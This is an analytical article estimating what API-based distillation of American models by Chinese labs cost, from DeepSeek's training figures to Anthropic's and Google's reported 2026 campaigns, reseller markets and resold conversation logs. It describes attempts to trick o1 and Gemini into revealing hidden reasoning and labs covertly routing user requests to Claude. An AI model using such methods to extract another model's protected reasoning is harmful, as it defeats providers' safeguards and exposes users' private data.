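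The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, but news reports have often attributed it to R1. CyberScoop, for example, described $6 million as the cost of R1's final training run. DeepSeek published a separate figure for R1, $294,000, in the supplementary material of the *Nature* paper. It calculated both figures by multiplying the hours its Nvidia H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

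| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
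| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

R1's $294,000 leaves out the cost of pretraining V3-Base, much as Alpaca's $600 left out what Meta had spent on LLaMA. Including V3 brings the total to about $5.9 million. That still excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek's V3 report acknowledges, earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. The company's real spending was far higher. High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, had put in at least $420 million, according to the House committee.

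The agencies are right that $5.6 million would not include any outputs that DeepSeek bought from American companies. But that figure covers only the computing for one training run, and DeepSeek did not present it as the full cost of the model. The agencies did not say how much they thought was missing. "True cost" is also ambiguous, since it could mean what DeepSeek paid for the data or what the American companies had spent developing the abilities it copied, which would be a much larger sum.

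### A hypothetical bill from OpenAI

In the absence of a query count, one can at least ask what R1's fine-tuning data would have cost if DeepSeek had bought all of it from OpenAI. The research group Epoch AI estimated the size of this dataset at 6.4 billion tokens, according to CNAS. o1's output price was $60 per million tokens:

6,400 million tokens × $60 per million = $384,000

That is more than DeepSeek's stated cost for training R1, but about 7% of the figure for V3. With DeepSeek's own count of 4.3 billion tokens, the bill would fall to about $259,000.

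This calculation is hypothetical because it assumes that OpenAI's models wrote the whole dataset. DeepSeek says that its own model wrote the reasoning examples, about three-quarters of the dataset, and that the computing for creating the data cost $10,000. A company that can produce its own traces that cheaply has little reason to pay OpenAI $384,000 for them, though it might have wanted a smaller number of o1's traces earlier, while its own model was weak.

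Another problem is that OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces but billed for them at the same $60 rate. OpenAI's sample usage record shows about 7.3 billed tokens for each visible one. If that ratio also held for o1, 6.4 billion visible tokens would have cost about $2.8 million, and they would have contained final answers instead of the long traces in R1's data. If DeepSeek's employees did trick o1 into writing out its reasoning, the cost would depend on how often the trick worked, which OpenAI has not disclosed. The $384,000 is therefore a ceiling only if DeepSeek bought each token once at list price, paid for no hidden tokens, and discarded no output.

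Other uses would have been much cheaper. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models for grading, which takes many input tokens and few output tokens. In late 2024 GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Having it read all 4.3 billion tokens of the dataset once and write a 100-token verdict on each example would have cost about $11,600. DeepSeek could also have bought only the general examples, such as writing and factual questions. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 177,812 of these, averaging 1,420 tokens each.

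| Hypothetical purchase | Cost at OpenAI's list price |
|---|---|
| The general examples, written by GPT-4o | $2,500 |
| One grading of every example by GPT-4o | $11,600 |
| 4.3 billion tokens from o1 | $259,000 |
| 6.4 billion tokens from o1 | $384,000 |
| 6.4 billion visible tokens from o1, with hidden reasoning billed | $2.8 million |

The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest, and there is no public evidence for preferring any of them. DeepSeek may also have paid less than list price if it used resellers, which often undercut the official rates, according to ＠IT.

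The only published count of DeepSeek's exchanges with an American model comes from Anthropic, which reported more than 150,000 with Claude in February 2026.

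## The large campaigns reported in 2026 and what they would have cost

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest of three that Anthropic disclosed on 23 February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic has since attributed 151 million exchanges over three months to a fourth Chinese company, Alibaba.

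These are counts of exchanges, and the cost depends on how many tokens each contained. At list price, the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns together could have cost between about $500,000 and $10 million. A company that bought access from a reseller may have paid a fraction of that, though some of the answers it paid for may not have come from Claude.

### What Anthropic and Google counted

| Reported in 2026 | Accused | Model queried | Exchanges | Period | Accounts |
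|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Claude | Over 150,000 | Not given | About 24,000, shared with the next two |
| February | Moonshot | Claude | Over 3.4 million | Not given | See above |
| February | MiniMax | Claude | Over 13 million | Not given | See above |
| February | Nobody named | Gemini | Over 100,000 | Not given | Not given |
| June | Operators affiliated with Alibaba | Claude | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | Almost 25,000 |
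| September | Alibaba | Claude | 151 million | May to July | Not given |

The June figure comes from a letter that Anthropic sent to the two senior members of the US Senate Banking Committee, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext (2026). The September figure comes from Anthropic's longer report on the misuse of Claude, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (Begeek, 2026) puts the report's total at nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and attributes about three-quarters of them to Alibaba. The dates come from Сизов's *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (2026). The two periods for Alibaba overlap by about five weeks, so adding 28.8 million to 151 million would probably count many exchanges twice.

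All the counts come from the providers. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, combined the February and June figures into a total of at least 44.8 million. SCSP warns in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that the figures are the provider's allegations, cover different periods, and have not been independently verified.

Google's case is much smaller. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises. The questions covered many kinds of task, which suggested to Google that somebody wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems detected the attempt as it happened and protected the reasoning traces, so the sender may have got little usable training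 data. Google also said that such attempts came from companies and researchers around the world.

### What the copiers wanted from Claude

Most of the traffic concerned agents and programming. According to Anthropic, MiniMax targeted agentic coding and the use of several tools together. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot targeted a wider range of skills, including data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. The Alibaba campaign reported in June targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) calls these Claude's most commercially valuable skills.

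DeepSeek, by contrast, had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. It also had Claude write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and produce inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders. Interconnects argued that 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and that a small team had probably sent them without much of the company knowing.

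Some of the accused companies' use of Claude may not have been distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote in their September advisory that MiniMax had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its own software development. Begeek mentions a campaign linked to Moonshot in which Claude analysed surveillance camera images. Such work is useful to a company whether or not it also trains on the results. If Anthropic's totals include it, part of the bill was for labour that the company would otherwise have paid someone else to do.

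### How Anthropic identified the companies

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in all three February attributions. It relied on network addresses, data attached to the requests and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same customers on their own platforms. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and that data in the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. Anthropic noticed that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so Anthropic could follow the campaign from data collection to launch.

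Anthropic's count of exchanges could be wrong even if it is right about who was responsible. It described a reseller network that mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so it had to decide which requests to count. Zilan Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, argues that Anthropic and the White House both misread this market. She found that the few large labs are far outnumbered by customers who simply want to use Claude, including professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists. Anthropic may have overcounted by including some of these customers' requests, or undercounted by missing some of the labs' accounts.

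Anthropic also has an interest here, because it competes with the companies it accused and its February post argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, found the early reaction notably sceptical. Many commentators pointed to Anthropic's own use of other people's writing, for which it had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion. At that point, Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against the three companies. A lawsuit would have given them a chance to examine the records behind the counts.

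### What the accused replied

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly responded to the February accusations when TechInformed covered them. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter.

The Chinese government gave the fullest answers. In July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build its new model, Kimi K3, the Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and were a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In its introduction, CSET notes that the ministry rejected the accusation while also arguing that both countries distil widely. The ministry did not discuss any particular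 count or account.

Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some independent researchers also questioned the case against Kimi K3 because of the lack of evidence, and that some of them pointed to the model's technical innovations. Two months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Moonshot had taken "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but they did not say how much.

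The ministry repeated its position on 9 September, the day after that advisory. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

### From exchanges to dollars

At the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that Interconnects assumed, the rounded total for Moonshot and MiniMax together is 150 to 400 billion tokens. The assumed length is an informed guess. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most expensive current model in February, cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The lowest and highest results are:

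150,000 million tokens × $5 per million = $750,000

400,000 million tokens × $25 per million = $10 million

The first line treats every token as input and the second treats every token as output. A real exchange has some of each.

The same calculation gives $1.4 million to $18 million for Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges, and $7.6 million to $94 million for the 151 million reported in September. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have cost $7,500 to $94,000. Google did not say which version of Gemini it was protecting, but 100,000 exchanges of this length would have cost $5,000 to $62,500 at Claude's prices.

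A programmer's blog made an independent estimate in the week of the February disclosure. The blogger zeetwii, in *So you want to steal a model?*, assumed 8,000 tokens per exchange and charged all of them at the output price:

16 million exchanges × 8,000 tokens × $25 per million = $3.2 million

By company, that comes to $30,000 for DeepSeek, $680,000 for Moonshot and $2.6 million for MiniMax. The blogger had found that ordinary conversations often run 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, assumed that the copiers were imitating them, and used 8,000 to get an upper bound. But agents generate much longer exchanges than people do when chatting. If Interconnects is right about the length, charging every token as output gives $4 million to $10 million, so $3.2 million isn't an upper bound. The $3.2 million estimate may still be too high, because much of an agent's traffic is input, which costs a fifth as much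 as output.

The cost also depends on which model was used. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so much of the traffic reported that month probably went to older models. The NSA, CISA and FBI list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 among the models Moonshot used. At Sonnet 4.5's list price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the range for Moonshot and MiniMax would fall to between $450,000 and $6 million. At Opus 4.1's price of $15 and $75, it would rise to between $2.25 million and $30 million.

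### Why an agent's exchanges are mostly input

An agent works in many steps, and each step is a separate request that repeats the instructions, the files the agent has read and everything else it has done so far. A long task therefore produces many exchanges that contain mostly the same text.

Suppose a coding agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files and takes 20 steps. In each step, Claude writes 500 tokens and a tool returns another 500, such as the results of a test. The first request has 10,000 input tokens, the second has 11,000, and the last has 29,000. The 20 exchanges use 390,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens in total, an average of 20,000 tokens each. That is well within the range that Interconnects assumed.

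Of the 390,000 input tokens, only 29,000 are new. The other 361,000 repeat text that Claude has already processed. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for text that it can reuse from a cache. Leaving out a small surcharge for storing the text, the session costs:

| | Tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated input | 361,000 | 180.5 cents | 18.1 cents |
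| New input | 29,000 | 14.5 cents | 14.5 cents |
| Output | 10,000 | 25.0 cents | 25.0 cents |
| **Total** | **400,000** | **$2.20** | **$0.58** |

Caching cuts the price of an exchange by nearly three-quarters, from 11 cents to about 2.9 cents. That is less than the 5 cents a 10,000-token exchange costs when it is all ordinary input, so even the $750,000 estimate isn't a minimum for Moonshot and MiniMax.

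The next table applies each set of assumptions to the reported counts, using Opus 4.6's prices throughout.

| Campaign | 10,000 tokens, all input | 25,000 tokens, all output | 8,000 tokens, all output | Agent example, no caching | Agent example, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $7,500 | $94,000 | $30,000 | $16,500 | $4,300 |
| Moonshot | $170,000 | $2.1 million | $680,000 | $370,000 | $98,000 |
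| MiniMax | $650,000 | $8.1 million | $2.6 million | $1.4 million | $370,000 |
| Alibaba, April to June | $1.4 million | $18 million | $5.8 million | $3.2 million | $830,000 |
| Alibaba, May to July | $7.6 million | $94 million | $30 million | $17 million | $4.3 million |

The highest figure in each row is about 22 times the lowest. The agent example is probably the closest match for the MiniMax and Alibaba campaigns, because both were aimed at agentic skills. It fits DeepSeek's grading requests less well, because those need a long input and a short verdict, and little besides the criteria would repeat between requests.

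Hidden reasoning could greatly raise the cached figures. If the 500 output tokens per step in the agent example were only the visible ones, and Claude also used hidden reasoning in the proportion found in OpenAI's sample usage record, the customer would pay for about 3,650 output tokens per step. A cached exchange would then cost nearly 11 cents instead of 2.9, eliminating the saving from the cache. The largest campaign may well have involved a lot of reasoning. It targeted the chain-of-thought reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a story in The Hacker News.

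### Billions of tokens or hundreds of billions

The American agencies referred to "billions of tokens" across "millions" of exchanges. Taken at face value, that suggests about 1,000 tokens per exchange, a tenth of the lowest number Interconnects considered. At that length, the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges would have cost between $82,000 and $410,000.

"Billions" could also mean hundreds of billions, which would remove the conflict. Or the agencies may have counted only the text that the American models wrote. In the agent example, Claude writes 10,000 of the 400,000 billed tokens. If the 16.4 million exchanges of Moonshot and MiniMax followed the same pattern, they would total 328 billion billed tokens, of which Claude would have written 8.2 billion.

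A copier who trains a student on agent sessions cares mainly about the smaller number, the tokens Claude wrote, because those are what the student learns to produce. By that count, the two campaigns together would have yielded less than half the 20 billion tokens in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. The exchange counts don't show how much of the 150 to 400 billion tokens Claude wrote, and if it wrote most of them, the campaigns would have yielded many times more than Olmo 3's set.

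### What resellers charge

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, so customers there usually buy access from resellers, known locally as transfer stations. Qian found that resellers typically charged one yuan, about 14 US cents, for usage that would cost a dollar at Anthropic's list price. Most prices were 10% to 30% of list price, and a few resellers charged as little as 5%.

At 10% to 30% of list price, the estimates above shrink accordingly:

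| Campaign | At list price | At 10% to 30% of list price |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot and MiniMax | $750,000 to $10 million | $75,000 to $3 million |
| Alibaba, April to June | $1.4 million to $18 million | $140,000 to $5.4 million |
| Alibaba, May to July | $7.6 million to $94 million | $760,000 to $28 million |

The accused companies probably bought at least some of their access from resellers. Anthropic wrote that the labs used commercial services that resell Claude, and the US advisory describes the same market. Neither source gives the prices the labs paid. Qian's prices are the ones resellers advertise to individual developers. A lab that needs tens of millions of exchanges might get a bulk discount, or it might pay more because resellers have a limited supply of cheap access.

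The newsletter item *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* says she relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, and that some claims have no independent confirmation. The prices are probably the most reliable part of her evidence, because resellers advertise openly and Chinese developers keep public lists comparing them.

Part of the discount comes from subscriptions. Anthropic's Max plan costs a flat $200 a month, and heavy use of it would cost far more through the API. Qian reports that resellers divide one plan among several customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk themselves and share them among teams of developers.

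The saving depends on how much of the plan's allowance the customers use. At API prices, $200 buys 8 million output tokens from Opus 4.6, or about 350 of the cached agent sessions described above. If the plan's limits allowed five times as many sessions and the customers used them all, each session would cost 80% less. Sharing a plan makes economic sense because one that sits idle most of the day saves little or nothing.

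Anthropic's exchange counts are hard to convert into dollars. Interconnects noted that Anthropic had not said in February whether the exchanges went through the API, the Claude app or Claude Code. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so multiplying their exchanges by an API price gives what the usage would have cost through the API, not what they paid.

Resellers also get some access fraudulently. Qian mentions accounts that criminals paid for with stolen cards, but says their share of the market is hard to establish. The price the copier pays is therefore a poor guide to what the campaign cost everyone else. Anthropic has to run its model for every request, whatever the customer pays and even if the payment later turns out to be fraudulent.

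### Discounts that buy less than they seem to

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill. Anthropic can reuse cached text only for the account that sent it. Qian points out that resellers often move a customer's requests between accounts, which loses the cache, so the customer pays full price for text that would otherwise be almost free. Some resellers may also inflate usage deliberately, though she says outsiders can hardly distinguish this from lost caching.

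For an agent, losing the cache can cancel out the whole discount. The session in the example costs $2.20 without caching and $0.58 with it. A reseller who charges 30% of list price but can't keep the cache would bill $0.66, which is more than an ordinary customer pays Anthropic directly. Without the cache, the reseller is cheaper only below about 26% of list price. At 10%, the session would cost $0.22. For short requests that don't repeat earlier text, caching makes no difference and the customer gets the full discount.

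A worse problem is that the answers may come from a different model. A customer who selects Claude Opus 4.7 may get one of Anthropic's smaller models or, in the worst case, a Chinese model such as GLM or Qwen relabelled as Claude. Qian cites a study by Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security that tested 17 resellers and found widespread substitution. On a benchmark of medical exam questions, the resold "Gemini-2.5" answered 37.00% correctly, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API.

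Such a gap would matter to anyone, but it matters especially to a copier. An ordinary programmer who gets a bad answer can ask again. A copier collects millions of answers automatically and then trains a student to reproduce them, including the poor ones. The price also has to cover the answers that came from the wrong model:

price per genuine answer = price per answer ÷ share of genuine answers

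If a reseller charges 20% of list price and half of the answers are genuine, the copier pays 40% of list price for each genuine answer. That is still cheap, but only if the copier can tell which answers are genuine. Testing them takes more work and perhaps more queries, and Qian notes that customers have no straightforward way to prove a substitution. Customers tend to notice it only on difficult tasks, where a copier would also want the stronger model.

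The results with QwQ-32B showed that a weaker teacher doesn't always ruin the student, but a copier who wants an open model's answers can run that model without a reseller. Alibaba develops Qwen, so a team there that bought relabelled answers could have paid for answers from its own company's model.

Substitution can also make spending estimates based on Anthropic's counts too low. Anthropic can count only the requests that reached Claude, so if a reseller sent some of a lab's requests to a different model, the lab paid for more exchanges than Anthropic counted.

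### Conversations as a second product

A reseller handles every prompt and answer, so it can keep them. Logs from coding agents contain real engineering problems, Claude's attempts to solve them, the results of its tool calls, and often a sign of whether the user accepted the solution. They are good fine-tuning data, and in one respect better than data a copier could generate, because the problems come from people who needed the answers.

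Qian reports that several Chinese developers said resellers offer access mainly to attract customers and make their profit from the logs. This would explain how some resellers can charge as little as 5% or 10% of list price. When she wrote, soon after the White House memo of April 2026, nobody had verified that resellers were systematically collecting and selling logs. She did find several datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, but their origin was unclear. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* overstates her claim when it summarises her article as saying outright that resellers sell the logs.

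The evidence became somewhat stronger in September. According to ClawBeat, Anthropic accused Chinese labs in its new report of buying users' transcripts from resellers, among other methods. Previously this had only been talk among developers. Anthropic can see the traffic through its own accounts well, but sales between resellers and labs happen elsewhere, so the strength of the accusation depends on how Anthropic learned of them.

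None of these accounts includes a price for logs. The price could be very low, because the reseller's ordinary customers have already paid for the answers and the reseller can sell the same log more than once. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer pays a reseller 22 cents for the agent session discussed earlier, and that the access costs the reseller 40 cents. The reseller loses 18 cents, but if it then sells the log to two labs for 10 cents each, it makes a profit of 2 cents. Each lab gets the session for about a sixth of what Anthropic would charge to generate it.

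Vicuna's builders also got their data cheaply, from ShareGPT, but the users there had chosen to share their chats. A lab that buys logs gets only what the reseller's customers happened to ask, so it can't request harder problems or several answers to the same question. It also has to remove private information, duplicates and answers from substituted models. This may hardly matter to a lab that wants ordinary programming work, but one that wants a particular kind of reasoning would probably still have to send its own prompts.

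Labs with many users can get realistic prompts without a reseller. ClawBeat reports that some labs fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude, and that some silently sent their customers' requests to Claude. In the second case, the customer pays the lab for what they think is a Chinese model's answer, and the lab can keep Claude's answer for training. Chinese models usually cost much less than Claude, so the customer's payment would cover only a small part of the cost of Claude's answer at list price. With a reseller's discount of 90%, it might cover most of the cost.

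These calculations leave out the harm to users, whose code and private conversations pass to a company they did not choose. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) focuses on this harm in its coverage of the September report, which accuses DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot of improper use of user data.

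## The costs side by side, and what the money bought

The known and estimated bills for copying run from $4 to perhaps tens of millions of dollars. For the 2026 campaigns, the table assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange at Claude Opus 4.6's list price, without caching or a reseller's discount. The low estimates treat all tokens as input, and the high estimates treat them all as output. The Gemini row also uses Opus 4.6's price. A dash means there is no public figure.

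| Case | Exchanges | Tokens | Teacher bill | Training cost | What the copier got | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,000 examples | About 25 million | Under $500 | Under $100 | A chatbot with its teacher's style | Makers' report, tokens estimated |
| Vicuna | 70,000 shared chats | 370 million in a later version | $0 | $300 | A better chatbot | Makers' report |
| s1 | 59,029 questions | 212 million | Possibly $0, or $106 to $8,500 at 2026 prices | About $20 | Much of its teacher's skill at competition mathematics | Training cost reported, bill estimated |
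| Layer of ada | About 13 million readings | About 10 million | $4 | None | One scrambled weight matrix | Measured |
| Layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | — | — | $8,000 | None | The same, if carried out | Estimated |
| DeepSeek and OpenAI | — | — | $2,500 to $2.8 million | $294,000 for R1, after $5.6 million for V3 | Disputed | Copying alleged, bill hypothetical |
| DeepSeek and Claude | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | $7,500 to $94,000 | — | Grades and reasoning | Count alleged, bill estimated |
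| Unnamed sender and Gemini | Over 100,000 | 1 to 2.5 billion | $5,000 to $62,500 | — | Probably little | Count alleged, bill estimated |
| Moonshot and Claude | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | $170,000 to $2.1 million | — | Answers on agents, coding and vision | Count alleged, bill estimated |
| MiniMax and Claude | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | $650,000 to $8.1 million | — | Answers on coding agents | Count alleged, bill estimated |
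| Alibaba and Claude, April to June | Over 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion | $1.4 million to $18 million | — | Answers on software engineering and agents | Count alleged, bill estimated |
| Alibaba and Claude, May to July | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion | $7.6 million to $94 million | — | Answers, including reasoning | Count alleged, bill estimated |

These cases rank very differently by query count than by dollar cost. Recovering ada's layer took about 13 million readings, roughly the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to MiniMax. But the layer cost $4, while MiniMax's exchanges would have cost at least $650,000 on these assumptions. Each reading from ada used less than one token, at $0.40 per million tokens. An exchange with Claude used about 13,000 times as many tokens, at 12.5 times the price or more. The 59,029 questions behind s1 were less than half a percent of ada's count,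 but they would cost $8,500 at the highest current prices.

Token counts are only a slightly better guide to cost. The s1 traces contain over eight times as many tokens as Stanford paid for to make Alpaca, but generating them with one of the cheapest OpenAI or Anthropic models of 2026 would cost about a fifth of what Stanford spent.

### What Epoch AI found in published scores

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, comes closest to a public measurement of how much distillation helps. It uses the scores of existing Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions to estimate how much less pretraining compute a distilled model needs to reach a given score. The estimated reduction was several-fold on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and more than a hundredfold on MATH, a set of competition problems.

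Ho found it suspicious that two tests gave such different answers. The students' scores also fell at different rates as the students got smaller:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

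The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME. Reporting only the MATH result makes the copy look far more complete than it is.

For a broader set of abilities, Ho had to rely on two rough comparisons. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of how its developers built it, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But OpenAI could train the mini models on its larger models' probabilities and internal activations, which an API customer can't do.

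Ho tentatively concluded that distillation can cut the computing needed for broad abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The tenfold mark matters because Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, combined.

Ho writes in a footnote that the Qwen students learned from R1's full token probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on 800,000 written examples. Training on text makes the result more relevant to copying through an API, provided the copier can get the teacher's reasoning as text.

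Larger purchases don't bring proportionally larger gains. *ReAD* (2026) distilled one ability at a time with different token budgets and tested the student model on its other abilities too. Past a point that varied by ability, more tokens added little to the target ability and did more damage to the others. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges therefore did not necessarily bring ten times the gain of MiniMax's 13 million.

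### Why outsiders can't isolate the effect

According to CNAS, a proper test on a frontier Chinese model would require training the same model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. The tester would need the developer's baseline model, its private training data, and the distilled data, which is scattered among several American companies. An outside analyst has none of these. Even an analyst who had all three would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on the training runs, and the result might not hold for the next generation of methods.

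Benchmark scores can't replace the experiment. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could explain this, since programming may be easier to copy, but a company with limited resources might also focus on the skills customers pay for. CNAS says both explanations predict the same scores.

The timing doesn't settle the question either. On an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025, according to approximate readings given by SCSP. Most of the narrowing therefore came well before the campaigns of 2026, although American officials date some of DeepSeek's copying to late 2024. SCSP warns that convergence does not establish causation.

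### Whether persistence shows a large benefit

CNAS nevertheless infers that the benefit is large. The accused companies are technically skilled and compete in a harsh market, and they put sustained effort into getting access to Claude. CNAS writes that "it would be a remarkable strategic error" if this effort were not helping them. It also cites the small size of China's industry for expert-written training data, and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that distillation was widespread.

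The argument shows that the companies expected to gain more than they spent, but it is weaker evidence of how much more, because they may not have spent much. At a reseller's usual discount, MiniMax's bill could have been well under $1 million, which a company might pay for a modest improvement in one product. Some of the traffic may also have been ordinary programming work.

CNAS also makes the volume sound larger than it was. It says the tokens taken from Claude, even divided among the three companies named in February, would exceed R1's fine-tuning dataset "by orders of magnitude". By its own figures (150 to 400 billion tokens against 6.4 billion), an equal third would be about 8 to 21 times the dataset. DeepSeek's actual share was smaller than the dataset, and every total includes input tokens.

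People with better access also disagree. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

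Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks the benefit is real but very uneven. A lab with no training pipeline for a skill can gain a lot quickly from the best model's answers. Lambert's example in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A Chinese lab could collect a frontier model's solutions to similar problems and use them for a first round of fine-tuning.

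By this account, most of the work comes after that, mainly extensive reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts, which the API bill doesn't include. Training on the teacher's data can even make the student worse. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance.

Lambert also thinks that Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on Kimi K3. This conflicts with the claim by the NSA, CISA and FBI that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Fable 5. Neither side has published evidence that settles the question.

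Beren (2026) goes further in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, and regards other models' outputs mainly as a way to start reinforcement learning. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that itself trains on such outputs. A student that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from, and a teacher's examples can get it past that stage. A lab can instead have the student try each problem many times and fine-tune it on the successes, though this takes more computing. Beren thinks that getting started is rarely the bottleneck, and that it is harder to build varied practice tasks the student can't cheat on and reliable programs to score them.

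### The teacher as task writer and grader

In Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Ben Thompson draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that the rise of reinforcement learning has made distillation more valuable, because Chinese labs can use frontier models as teachers and don't have to build practice environments from scratch.

Anthropic's account of the February campaigns offers some support for this. It says that copiers wanted either answers to train on or "tens of thousands of unique tasks" for reinforcement learning. Lambert and Beren both describe good tasks as a bottleneck, which a teacher that writes them could help ease. At Opus 4.6's output price, 50,000 tasks of 5,000 tokens each would cost only $6,250. There is no public measurement of how many of them would be usable.

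A teacher can also score the student's attempts, as DeepSeek had Claude do. CNAS points out that a sum is easy to check, but judging whether a model has correctly translated a whole codebase into another programming language takes a very capable grader.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tested a version of this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as the student. For each mathematics problem:

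1. The teacher wrote four solutions and the student made eight attempts.
2. The teacher compared the two groups and wrote 4 to 12 yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5.
3. The teacher checked each attempt against the criteria, without seeing its own solutions again.
4. Reinforcement learning made the student's higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

If v_k is 1 when an attempt meets criterion k and 0 when it doesn't, and w_k is the criterion's weight, the attempt's reward is

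r = Σ_k w_k v_k / Σ_k w_k

In one problem, the student had to find where n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 is divisible by 2,024. It never is, because the expression is always odd. One attempt factorised the expression correctly but missed this argument, and earned 17 of 22 points. Another invented a derivation, guessed 337, and earned 5. When the teacher gave each attempt a single overall mark instead, the scores were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.55.

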